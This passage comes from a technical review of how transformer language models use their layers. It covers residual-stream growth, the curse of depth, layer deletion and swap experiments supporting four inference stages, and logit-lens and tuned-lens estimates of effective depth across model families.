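Liu and colleagues conclude that averaging likely explains most middle layers. They acknowledge that they did not derive their loss formula from first principles and cannot rule out other mechanisms that would give the same results.

They also say composition may take a weaker form, in which groups of layers do different jobs and the layers within each group average their errors. Adding layers would then mostly enlarge the existing groups. As an example, they cite a causal-tracing experiment in which two groups of layers seemed to contribute to recalling a fact.

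This version is the most useful for carrying findings between models. If the groups grow in proportion to the model, their order and the relative depth of their boundaries should carry over. The best layer within a group may not carry over, because its neighbours do nearly the same thing. The first and last layers are exceptions, because their large updates stay at the two ends of the model however many layers it has.

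### The growing residual stream

Normalisation is another reason a layer's influence can shrink. Most current language models use pre-norm, which rescales only the copy of the residual stream that a layer reads, so the stream itself tends to get longer with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives that if the layers' outputs are independent vectors of length 1, each layer adds 1 to the expected squared length of the stream, so its length is about √l after l layers.

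The next layer's output is then 1/√l as long as the stream, or 29% after 12 layers and 11% after 80. Later layers and the final output map receive the stream only after rescaling, so this ratio limits how much any one layer can change their input. *ResiDual* (2023) reached a similar result for the model as a whole: adding an Nth layer changes the output by about 1/√N.

Stream growth and averaging predict different patterns across layers. If growth were the only cause, updates would get weaker from one layer to the next within a model, and the average turn would shrink by a factor of about 2.6 between a 12-layer model and an 80-layer one. Averaging predicts that updates are equally strong at every layer and that the average turn shrinks by a factor of 6.7. The Pythia measurements are closer to the averaging prediction, perhaps because trained layers can compensate for a longer stream by producing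 longer outputs.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that growing variance in the residual stream of a pre-norm model can leave late layers doing almost nothing. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that this variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. If it grows exponentially, the sensitivity of the model's output to its input stays below a fixed limit at any depth, so very late layers must nearly copy their input. If it grows linearly, their bound on this sensitivity keeps rising with depth, so the theory does not show that late layers must become idle.

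Their experiments are more direct, comparing two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in normalisation. With pre-norm, the late layers changed the direction of the stream very little. With post-norm, which rescales the stream itself after each addition, it was the early layers that changed its direction little. Deleting single layers gave a matching pattern. Since both models had the same depth, the position of the weak layers depended on the choice of normalisation.

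### Training or depth

Training alone can also change how much the late layers contribute. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, compared 24-layer models with the same final architecture. They trained one in the usual way and grew the others from four layers by repeatedly inserting copies of middle layers. On a task of tracking variables' values, the usual model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept improving up to the last layer. One grown model and the usual model had the same loss of 1.96 on new text, so models can reach equal loss while using their depth differently.

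Slowing the growth of the stream is not always enough. To slow it, Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the rescaled input of layer l by 1/√l, and they reported lower loss in models with up to 7 billion parameters. When Kapl and colleagues tried it, their model reached its final accuracy even earlier than the usual model did. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), loss with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while loss with ordinary pre-norm kept improving up to 256 layers.

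Deep models can also perform badly because researchers tuned the training settings on shallow ones. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, multiply each layer's output by a factor that depends on the total number of layers:

h(l+1) = h(l) + L^(−α) × F(h(l))

F stands for the layer's computation, and α = 0 gives the standard design. With α = 1 and matching adjustments to other settings, the same learning rate worked well for models with 2 to 128 layers. With α = 0 or 0.5, the best learning rate changed with depth. Compared with a common method that adjusts settings only for width, α = 1 saved 12% of the training compute for a model of the best shape and 34% for one with 179 layers.

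Dey and colleagues attribute part of the gain to avoiding "lazy" layers, which make little use of the network's nonlinearity because their features stay close to a linear function of the weights. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) tested α = 0, 0.5 and 1 with another type of optimiser. Even with the best learning rate for each model, loss fell consistently with depth only at α = 1.

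*Inside the Loop* (2026) gives another example of a deep model limited by how it was trained. A 32-layer model failed to learn to follow a permutation through many steps, but succeeded at the same learning rate when the training loss also included its predictions at layers 8, 16 and 24.

The same study found that a looped model could learn the task without this help. A looped model runs the same layers several times, so it can execute 24 layers with the weights of only 4. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) found in *From Growing to Looping* that two such models relied more on their late layers than a standard 24-layer model did, and that their residual streams grew more slowly. The relative size of their attention output rose and fell in a four-layer cycle. A single peak layer would describe such a profile poorly, because similar peaks could recur every four layers.

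Weight sharing may not cause the difference. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) measured the KL divergence between each layer's logit-lens prediction and the final prediction. They defined effective depth as the first layer after the divergence peaks where it falls to 2 nats (the natural-log unit of information). A standard model reached this point at layer 20. A model that executed the same number of layers, but normalised the stream and added back an early representation partway through, reached it at layer 24, whether or not its two passes shared weights.

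These experiments suggest that weak late layers result largely from training and design. The shrinking contribution of the average layer is harder to avoid, because more layers divide a change of limited size. Setting α = 1 keeps every layer learning, but it does so by scaling each layer's output by 1/L.

### Cutoffs for an important layer

This shrinkage affects any measurement of a single layer. Under averaging, deleting a middle layer moves the final vector by about 1/L. For small changes, the KL divergence from the original prediction grows with the square of that movement, so the divergence falls as 1/L². Going from 12 layers to 80 shrinks the movement by a factor of 6.7 and the KL divergence by a factor of 44.

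If deleting a typical middle layer of a 12-layer model gives a KL divergence of 0.2 nats, the same calculation gives 0.0045 nats for an 80-layer model. A cutoff of 0.1 nats would classify every such layer as important in the first model and none in the second, although the middle layers together contribute the same amount in both. The exact factor is uncertain because deleting one layer of 12 may be too large a change for the approximation, and real layers do not all contribute equally.

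Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained four models with the same width and different depths. In each model, they replaced one layer at a time with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as effective if the loss rose by more than 10%.

| Layers | Effective layers | Share of all layers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 100% |
| 16 | 13 | 81% |
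| 24 | 15 | 63% |
| 32 | 18 | 56% |

The paper's text gives slightly different shares for the shallowest and deepest models, 75% and 53%, but the share still falls with depth. Muhtar and colleagues interpret this as evidence that deeper models waste layers. But the cutoff does not separate a layer that does nothing from one that raises the loss by 9%, and averaging predicts more of the latter as depth increases. The deepest model also had the lowest loss, so its extra layers helped somewhat.

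Another of their measures, the causal score, is the average effect that skipping a layer has on the updates of later layers, divided by the square root of the number of layers. So if the average effect is identical, a 32-layer model's score is 39% lower than a 12-layer model's.

Removing the same fraction of each model, such as one layer of 12 and six or seven adjacent layers of 80, gives a fairer comparison. Adding up the effects of seven separate deletions is not equivalent to removing seven layers together. If the layers push the residual stream in a shared direction, removing seven together moves the final vector seven times as far as removing one, so the KL divergence is about 49 times as large rather than seven times.

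## Deleting and swapping single layers: the evidence for stages of inference

Veit and colleagues found in 2016 that deleting one layer from an image-recognition network with residual connections usually did little harm, although the first layer mattered far more than the rest. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 32-layer language model Pythia-6.9B, as far as they knew the first such test on a transformer. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its loss.

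This result fits iterative inference, the idea that every layer slightly improves a prediction already present in the residual stream. Belrose and colleagues also compared each layer's update with the direction that would raise the loss fastest. At every layer, the update pointed slightly away from that direction at least 95% of the time. The cosine similarity never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, but random vectors of the same dimension would rarely reach even 0.0006.

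Lad and colleagues propose that layers also specialise, in four successive stages. Without specialisation, all layers would have the same job, and there would be no stage boundaries to transfer from one model to another.

### The experiments

Lad and colleagues ran their models on one million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. Swapping two neighbouring layers changed the order 1-2-3-4-5 to 1-2-4-3-5, for example, while deleting layer 3 instead left 1-2-4-5. They scored each change by KL divergence and by top-1 agreement, the share of tokens for which the most likely next token stayed the same.

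The first version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, from 2024, covered the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. A June 2025 revision added Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, for a total of 16 models with 12 to 48 layers, although the main deletion and swap results come from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Both versions give a top-1 agreement of 72–95%, as does the abstract of the later NeurIPS version. The NeurIPS abstract renames the fourth stage "residual calibration" and calls the four stages a "hypothesis" rather than a "framework", the term used in the June abstract.

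The 72–95% range cannot include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. The damaged models spread their probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one wrong token. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, which converts each token into a form that later layers can use.

In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Some algebra shows why this might be expected. If neighbouring layers A and B receive the stream h, the normal and swapped results are:

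normal: h + A(h) + B(h + A(h))

swapped: h + B(h) + A(h + B(h))

The original and swapped orders both keep the main contributions of layers A and B. They differ only in how much each layer's output changes the other's, whereas deleting A also removes A's own contribution. A harmless swap therefore means that the two layers depend little on each other's output, which could be true even if their functions are unrelated.

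Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, found direct evidence that interchangeable layers can perform different functions. Llama 2 7B tolerated having its middle layers skipped or swapped, but replacing a run of them with copies of the central layer harmed performance more than skipping them.

The effect of deleting a layer is also ambiguous, because later layers may rely on its average output as a constant. Setting the output to zero removes that constant along with any information about the text. Replacing the output with its average would remove only the information about the text. Lad and colleagues used zero so that deletions would match their swaps.

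### The four stages

| Stage | Proposed job | Main signature | Approximate location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join tokens into words and names | Attention to nearby tokens; severe damage from deletion | First layers |
| Feature engineering | Work out meaning from context | Probes improve while the logit lens stays uncertain | Up to the midpoint |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | More prediction neurons; falling logit-lens KL | From the midpoint, strongest near 85% |
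| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates | More suppression neurons; larger MLP output | Roughly the last 10% |

To look for evidence of detokenization, Lad and colleagues measured how much attention each token paid to the previous 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens. Attention in early layers concentrated on nearby tokens, and this preference faded with depth. They also built 16-token sequences in which the last four tokens formed a single word, such as "refurbishments". In one attention head in layer 2 of Pythia-2.8B, the last token of the word attended most strongly to the word's first token. The pattern was absent when the last four tokens did not form a word.

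*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) provides evidence for the detokenization stage from interventions that located it mainly in the early layers of every architecture tested. A linear probe on early-layer activations could also separate words the model would reassemble successfully from words it would not.

Lad and colleagues describe detokenization as attention-heavy and say that MLP output grows in the last stage. But the ratio of attention output to MLP output is a poor way to find where detokenization ends. MLP output grew towards the end of all 16 models, so the ratio would fall even if attention output stayed constant.

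The evidence for feature engineering comes from two measurements. Linear probes tested whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences, and their accuracy peaked near the middle of each model. At that depth the logit lens still spread its probability over many tokens, which suggests that the model had computed the word's meaning but was not yet using it to choose the next token. But the probes were only about 52% to 64% accurate, and guessing would give 50%. With 1,000 test items, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is large enough to move the peak by several layers.

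Prediction ensembling can be seen in the model's weights. Multiplying an MLP neuron's output weights by the model's output map shows how the neuron changes the score of every token in the vocabulary. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens, and a suppression neuron strongly lowers the scores of a few. Prediction neurons began to appear around the midpoint of the models and were densest at about 85% of depth. The logit-lens KL divergence fell fastest as prediction neurons became more common.

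These two signatures are not fully independent, because both use the final output map. An early neuron could promote a token in a form that later layers convert, and neither method would detect it. This weakness, which the tuned lens corrects for, could make prediction appear to start later than it does.

To test whether such neurons work together, Lad and colleagues trained probes on 32 of them in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Groups of prediction neurons were more accurate than any single neuron, and sometimes more accurate than the model itself. The best single neurons were suppression neurons. The density of both types varied widely between model families. In the best Phi models, prediction and suppression neurons made up nearly 15% and 25% of the neurons in a layer, several times their density in GPT-2 or Pythia. A fixed density would therefore be a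 poor threshold for locating the boundary.

In the last stage, residual sharpening, prediction neurons decline over about the last 10% of layers and suppression neurons increase sharply. Lad and colleagues tested this stage by running blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks from the second half of a model made its final prediction more confident, and repeating earlier blocks increased its confidence less. Five layers are 42% of GPT-2 small but 10% of GPT-2 XL, so a single repeated block in the smaller model covers parts of several stages.

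### Where the boundaries fall

The first layer follows the same-index rule, but it is less clear how far detokenization extends beyond it. Attention to nearby tokens fades gradually, and Lad and colleagues found word-joining heads throughout the first half of the models but don't specify a sharp end to the stage.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues grouped layers by the similarity of their activations. They counted two beginning layers in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B and three in the 40-layer Llama 2 13B. Proportional growth would give 2.5 layers in the larger model, so the count fits, but one layer is the smallest increase they could have observed. An 80-layer model separates the rules better because it would have two beginning layers under the same-index rule and five under the same-fraction rule. They report that the beginning and middle groups grew in proportion to depth across model scales. The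 ending group was only one or two layers in both smaller models.

The boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling has the best evidence for falling at a fixed fraction of a model's depth. Lad and colleagues swapped neighbouring layers and compared each moved layer's output with its own original output and with that of the layer it replaced. In the first half of the model, a moved MLP's output resembled that of the layer it replaced, which suggests that their functions overlap. In the second half, its output stayed close to its original output and was nearly perpendicular to those of its neighbours. The change occurred about halfway through both the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B and the 48-layer GPT-2 XL.

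For layer 12 of the Pythia model, the same-index rule predicts that the corresponding layer in GPT-2 XL is layer 12, the same-fraction rule predicts layer 24, and the same-distance rule predicts layer 36. These predictions are too far apart to be confused by an error of a few layers. However, the comparison involves only two models, and they come from different families.

For the last boundary, depth resolution matters much more. The table converts the approximate fractions into layer positions; the 80-layer row is an extrapolation.

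| Layers in the model | Midpoint | Peak of prediction neurons (85%) | Start of the last 10% | Layers in the last 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 10.2 | 10.8 | 1.2 |
| 24 | 12 | 20.4 | 21.6 | 2.4 |
| 48 | 24 | 40.8 | 43.2 | 4.8 |
| 80 | 40 | 68 | 72 | 8 |

In a 12-layer model, the peak of the prediction neurons and the start of their decline are only 0.6 layers apart, so they are barely distinguishable in a layer profile. A last stage that always took one layer would also look almost the same as one that took 10% of the model's depth, but the two would differ by nearly four layers in GPT-2 XL and by seven in an 80-layer model.

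With one layer each for the first and last stages, GPT-2 small has only ten layers left for the two middle stages. Swaps are coarser than deletions because each one affects two layers, which make up 17% of a 12-layer model but 4% of a 48-layer one. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages may occur within one layer, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. GPT-2 small can show that the signatures come in the expected order, but it is a poor model for measuring how many layers each stage spans.

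The final layer also behaves differently between model families. Swapping the last two layers severely damaged the predictions of some models, much as swapping the first two did, while the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) found that shuffling either the early layers or the last two sharply raised perplexity. A sensitive region of one or two layers fits the same-distance rule, even if the rise in suppression neurons before it scales with depth.

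### Depth and robustness

The 2024 abstract also said that models with more layers were more robust to deletion and swapping. Later abstracts omit this claim, but an appendix to the June 2025 revision still suggests that extra layers may give a model more redundancy.

Comparing single layers makes this claim almost unavoidable. One layer is 8.3% of GPT-2 small's depth and 2.1% of GPT-2 XL's, so deleting a layer removes four times as large a share of the smaller model. Under the averaging account of depth, the deletion also moves the smaller model's final vector four times as far, which makes the KL divergence about 16 times as large.

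The effect on top-1 agreement could be just as misleading. A prediction changes when the damage exceeds the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens. If small gaps of every size are about equally common, the number of changed predictions is proportional to the damage. If a 12-layer model keeps 72% of its predictions and changes 28%, a 48-layer model would change a quarter as many, or 7%, and keep 93%. The two ends of the reported 72–95% range may not come from the shallowest and deepest models, but a difference in layer size alone could produce a range that wide.

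Swaps exaggerate the difference between shallow and deep models even more than deletions do. If each layer's output shrinks as 1/L, so does its response to a change in its input. The effect of a swap depends on the product of the two, so it shrinks as 1/L², and the KL divergence shrinks as 1/L⁴. Going from 12 layers to 48 would reduce the divergence by a factor of 256, though the exact factor is uncertain, as it is for deletion.

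A fair test would delete one layer from GPT-2 small, two adjacent layers from GPT-2 medium, three from GPT-2 large and four from GPT-2 XL. For swaps, it would exchange two neighbouring layers in the smallest model and two neighbouring blocks of four layers in the largest. If the largest model still lost less performance, depth would have made it more robust in a way that matters for transferring findings. Results from Sun, Pickett and colleagues hint that it might not. When they skipped partitions of the middle layers at several model sizes, the partitions' importance followed a "surprisingly uniform pattern".

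Using equal fractions would still leave some confounds. Lad and colleagues compared GPT-2 XL with Pythia-1.4B, which has a similar number of parameters but half as many layers. They found smoother trends in GPT-2 XL and more redundant attention heads in its second half. They suggest that the extra layers may be responsible, but that GPT-2's training with dropout may also have contributed. Dropout randomly sets some activations to zero during training, which trains the model to work when parts are missing.

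The layers also differ in size. A standard layer has about 12d² parameters, where d is the width of the residual stream. This comes to 31 million in GPT-2 XL and 50 million in Pythia-1.4B, so deleting a layer removes fewer parameters from GPT-2 XL. Pythia also runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so its 24 layers take 24 sequential steps, while GPT-2 XL runs them one after the other and takes 96 steps over its 48 layers. GPT-2 XL therefore has twice as many layers but four times the sequential depth.

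Comparing Pythia models of equal depth, such as Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, is a cleaner way to test the effect of layer size. The four Pythia models in the study are less useful for testing the effect of depth, because one layer's share of the total depth only varies from 4.2% in the two shallower models to 3.1% in the two deeper ones.

Layer count alone does not determine how robust a model is to losing a layer. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) ablated each of the 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M, a small model from another family. Ablating the twelfth layer multiplied perplexity by about 635, far more than ablating the second, while ablating the eighteenth slightly improved it. Pythia-6.9B has only two more layers, yet Belrose and colleagues found no such critical layer in its middle. The models also differ in size, design and training, so the comparison cannot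 identify the cause.

### Stages in larger and newer models

The deepest model Lad and colleagues tested was GPT-2 XL, released in 2019. Evidence on deeper models comes mostly from other measurements. In the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that skipping layers in the second half changed the current prediction but had little effect on predictions for later tokens. This is the expected result if those layers mainly prepare the output.

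*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) found four stages in the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B as it solved arithmetic word problems: recognising the type of problem, planning the operation, filling in the numbers and computing the answer. The paper identified them from successive drops in the similarity between the activations for different problems, followed by a readout in the last layers. The same sequence appeared in a 42-layer Gemma 2 model and a 48-layer Qwen 2.5 model, which supports transferring the order of the stages between models. However, these stages are specific to the task and do not match those of Lad and colleagues, so finding four stages in both studies is not itself a replication.

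*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses other measurements and proposes a different division of the layers, into three phases. In the first 20% of depth, attention mixes information broadly between tokens. From 20% to 85%, the first token of the text has an extremely long vector, many attention heads focus on it, and mixing largely stops. In the last 15%, the vectors become more equal in length and attention shifts to specific nearby tokens.

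The middle phase is known to start when an MLP writes the long vector to the first token. In Llama 3 8B, stopping the first layer's MLP from writing to that token kept the vector from forming, and the heads no longer focused on the token. The phase started at the first of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers, but at layer 5 of the 24-layer Pythia-410M, whatever the input, so neither a fixed layer number nor a fixed fraction of depth gives the starting point in both models.

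The 85% boundary is close to the peak of the prediction neurons, but the three-phase account has no boundary at the midpoint, where Lad and colleagues see a clear change. Both accounts could be right, since attention can keep the same pattern while the MLPs start doing something else. The largest model in the three-phase study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, has 120 billion parameters but only 36 layers, so it provides little evidence about deeper models.

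A change in architecture can remove a phase. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reproduced the three phases in a standard transformer, but found no clear compressed middle phase in models with gated attention. Gating can scale down a head's output directly, which makes it less necessary for the head to focus on the first token when its output would not be useful.

Adding layers does not always stretch the stages, either. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examined Ouro 2.6B, a looped model whose developers trained 24 layers and then duplicated them to make 48. Each half of the 48-layer block went through the full sequence of stages seen in an ordinary Llama model. A change at the midpoint of the original 24 layers would therefore appear twice, near layers 12 and 36, whereas the same-fraction rule would place it once, at layer 24. Another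 looped model, Huginn-0125, showed no recognisable stages. Before converting layer numbers for models like these, a researcher needs to know how the developers added the layers.

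## How far into the network the answer forms: effective depth across model families

The clearest boundary in Lad and colleagues' four stages lies near the middle of a model, where layers start turning features into a prediction. Researchers have tried to locate this change by measuring effective depth, the layer after which a model mostly refines its current prediction. The definition does not specify how to measure refinement or how much of it counts as "mostly". In one 48-layer model, different choices change the estimate by more than a third of the model's depth.

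### What the two lenses measure

The earliest evidence came from the logit lens, which works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens, and its average probabilities differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. For comparison, the average final-layer probabilities of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ from each other by only 0.0068 bits.

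Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for these failures. The average output of the remaining layers, which the logit lens leaves out, may be far from zero. The directions in which layers store information also drift with depth, so the final output map can decode early layers incorrectly. The tuned lens uses an offset to correct for the missing average and a matrix to correct for the drift. Its predictions had lower perplexity than the logit lens's in every model family Belrose and colleagues tested, and the tests included a model with 20 billion parameters.

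Both problems can make a prediction seem to form too late. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that in a 12-layer model, the logit lens reached 10.8% top-1 accuracy at layer 6, while the tuned lens had reached 10.7% by layer 2, a delay of four layers, or a third of the model. The delay was less than two layers at 17% accuracy, and the two lenses agreed at the end.

In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) found a larger gap in eight Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 models. At the first layer, a tuned lens ranked the model's final prediction first at roughly a fifth to a third of positions, compared with about 1% for the logit lens. Over the long stretch of middle layers, the tuned lens rose to about 56%, while the logit lens stayed between 3% and 10%.

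The tuned lens's learned correction may make some of the changes that later layers would have made, so it is not necessarily the more accurate of the two lenses. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compared how well each lens predicts the best layer for steering, which changes a model's output by adding a vector to the residual stream. In Gemma-2-2B, the layer with the best logit-lens reading was the best layer for steering, or nearly so, in four of five task families, while the tuned lens found the right layer in only one. But in a Qwen model, the logit lens gave a score of 0.002 for geography at layer 27, where the tuned lens gave 0.576.

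The logit lens therefore shows the layer at which the output map can decode the answer directly, and the tuned lens shows the layer at which a linear correction can recover it. These layers can be far apart, so a comparison between a shallow and a deep model has to use the same lens for both.

### A change of role near the middle

Csordás and colleagues took several measurements that need no lens, mostly on Llama 3.1 70B processing grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. The ratio of the layers' output size to the residual stream's length dropped midway through the model, most steeply for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. Steady growth of the stream would not produce such a drop. If the stream's length grows as the square root of the layer number and the layers' outputs stay the same size, the ratio falls by only 12% between layers 35 and 45.

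The direction of the outputs changed at about the same depth. The cosine similarity between a layer's output and the residual stream is positive when the layer strengthens what is already there and negative when it erases something. After a short positive phase, the similarity was negative for most layers in the first half, then became positive near the middle. The measure is incomplete because it shows only the erasure when a layer erases one feature and writes another.

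Csordás and colleagues then skipped each layer, but only for tokens up to a chosen position in the text. At later positions, they measured how much this changed the contribution c of each later layer:

change = ‖c(original) − c(after skipping)‖ / ‖c(original)‖

In this test, layers in the second half of the network had little effect on future tokens, except for a few at the very top. But second-half layers were about as important as early ones for the model's predictions overall. The logit lens's KL divergence from the final prediction also started to fall around the network's midpoint.

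The same drop in relative size appeared near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, which have 32 and 126 layers. This range of depths makes the family a good test of the transfer rules. If the drop is at layer 16 in the 8B model, the same-index rule predicts layer 16 in the 70B and 405B models, the same-distance rule predicts layers 64 and 110, and the same-fraction rule predicts layers 40 and 63. Only the same-fraction rule puts the drop near the middle of all three models. The predictions are so far apart that misreading a plot by several layers would not change this result.

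The Qwen 3 models fit this pattern less well. The outputs of their late layers kept more of their relative size, especially in the 14B model, and Csordás and colleagues say that the 32B model "uses all its layers". The 32B model's early layers hardly built on one another's output for earlier tokens, and most integration across tokens began around layer 40 of 64. Its late layers still had less effect on future predictions. The weaker effect on future tokens seen in Llama is therefore more general than the drop in relative size.

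Most of these results come from only 10 GSM8K prompts, and the skipping experiments report the maximum effect over all prompts and positions. Csordás and colleagues chose the maximum because a late layer might matter only rarely. A small maximum therefore means that the layer had little effect anywhere in the sample, but a large one could come from a single token and is weak evidence of what the layer usually does.

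### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in steps within one forward pass, each step has to come after the layers that computed its inputs. Longer problems should then reach later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer index weighted by each layer's importance e(l):

d = Σ l × e(l) / Σ e(l)

They used 20 examples for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and for each number of reasoning steps in MQuAKE, whose questions require combining several facts. The score did not rise with difficulty on either dataset. In a separate arithmetic test, they replaced one token's stream with an uninformative average at different layers. All the tokens mattered until about the middle of the model, and those needed for later steps did not stay important for longer than the others.

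The depth score could miss some kinds of extra computation. It measures a layer's importance by its effect on future tokens, so it leaves out what late layers do for the current token, where their effect is largest. It also uses the maximum effect, so a late layer can score as highly on an easy problem where only one token depends on it as on a hard problem where many do.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) used a more controlled test. Models read short family stories and had to name the relationship between two people, which required combining 2 to 10 stated relationships. Every answer was a single token, and there were 100 stories of each length. The models were from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 14 billion parameters.

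In the largest models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer began to appear in the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they also did poorly on the task, so there may have been little successful reasoning to detect. Curth and colleagues call the evidence from pretrained models limited. Their patching experiments also suggested that models use more layers to combine information across tokens for longer chains.

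Other work also points to some composition across layers. *Turbo Connection* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Biran and colleagues that models resolve the first step of two-step questions in lower layers and the second step in higher ones. This finding is compatible with the results on Llama 3.1 70B if both steps usually finish by the middle of the network.

Training also affects effective depth. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation did use later layers, but fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of data had only a marginal effect. Curth and colleagues saw a clearer effect after fine-tuning GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories, especially when they did not try to preserve the models' general language ability. Transformers therefore need not have a fixed effective depth, and fine-tuning may change it without changing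 the number of layers.

### Three effective depths for one model

Hu and colleagues used these ideas to measure effective depth in three ways across Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined it as the layer where the cosine similarity turns from negative to positive, where the logit-lens KL divergence falls below half its maximum, or where the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the model's own top five first exceeds 0.3. The table shows their results for the instruction-tuned models on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, as a share of total depth, with the number of remaining layers in brackets.

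| Model | Layers | Cosine changes sign | KL below half its maximum | Top-5 overlap above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 (11) | 0.79 (6) | 0.86 (4) |
| 7B | 28 | 0.64 (10) | 0.93 (2) | 0.96 (1) |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58 (20) | 0.85 (7) | 0.96 (2) |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69 (20) | 0.95 (3) | 0.97 (2) |

The estimate depends more on the measure than on the model. In the 14B model, 20 layers remain for refinement by the cosine measure and 2 by the overlap measure. Both figures can be right because the measures detect different events. Layers can begin to strengthen existing features long before the output map can decode the answer from the residual stream.

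Hu and colleagues conclude that the ratio is stable across sizes, with a mild upward trend on the two lens measures. Layer count alone cannot explain that trend. The KL ratio rises by 0.17 from the 1.5B model to the 32B model, but it is already up 0.14 at 7B, which has the same 28 layers as the 1.5B model. It then falls at 14B, which has 20 more layers. The 1.5B and 7B models differ in width and number of attention heads, and either of these or something in their training could explain the rise between them.

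Effective depth also depends on the task, but it does not consistently increase with difficulty. By the cosine measure, it was 3 to 5 layers later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag in all four models. It was 1 to 3 layers earlier on AIME24 than on GSM8K, although AIME24 consists of much harder competition problems. Hu and colleagues also tested versions of the models that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of reasoning, and found no general increase in effective depth.

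These measures can be unreliable. For the 1.5B reasoning model on GSM8K, the KL measure gave layer 1, a ratio of 0.07, but it gave 0.75 on HellaSwag and 0.89 on AIME24. The overlap measure gave 0.86 on GSM8K. The model is unlikely to have finished forming its answers by layer 1 on only one of the three datasets. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, particularly the two based on the logit lens, are somewhat unstable.

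### How a threshold moves the boundary

A simple profile shows how such a collapse can happen. Suppose that the KL divergence stays at a constant value K through the first half of a model and then falls in a straight line to zero at the last layer. It drops below a fraction q of its maximum at this relative depth:

depth = 1 − q/2

With the half-maximum threshold (q = 0.5), the effective depth is 0.75. With a threshold of one tenth, it is 0.95. In an 80-layer model, the same profile therefore gives layer 60 or layer 76, depending on the threshold.

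The maximum usually comes from the early layers, where the logit lens is least reliable. If one early layer had a false reading of 2K, half the maximum would become K, and the effective depth would move from 0.75 to 0.5 even if nothing changed in the second half of the model. If the false reading were 3K, every layer after it would be below half the maximum, so the effective depth would be in the first few layers. A brief spike in the first layers could explain the layer 1 result, although the ratio alone cannot confirm it.

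A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but it can make two models whose curves have the same shape seem to settle at different depths. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues used a threshold of 2 nats in their comparison of standard and looped models. On the simple profile, 2 nats corresponds to a depth of 0.88 if K is 8 nats and 0.92 if K is 12. Reporting the result at several thresholds shows whether a difference between models depends on the threshold chosen.

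Researchers also need to decide how to treat a prediction that changes and then changes back. In an example from *LayerSkip* (2024), a model predicted the word "range" as early as layer 7, switched to something else between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range", so the answer's first appearance and the last change are about 20 layers apart. Curth and colleagues found a related pattern in almost all their models. The logit lens gave family relationships high probability from about two thirds of the way up, then somewhat lower probability in the final layers. An effective depth based on the first layer where the probability crosses a threshold would miss that late drop.

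### Different tokens settle at different depths

Averaging over tokens hides even larger differences. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and describes a process of guessing and then refining. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of those early guesses.

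How long this took depended on the kind of token. The layers below are averages, and both models have 32 layers.

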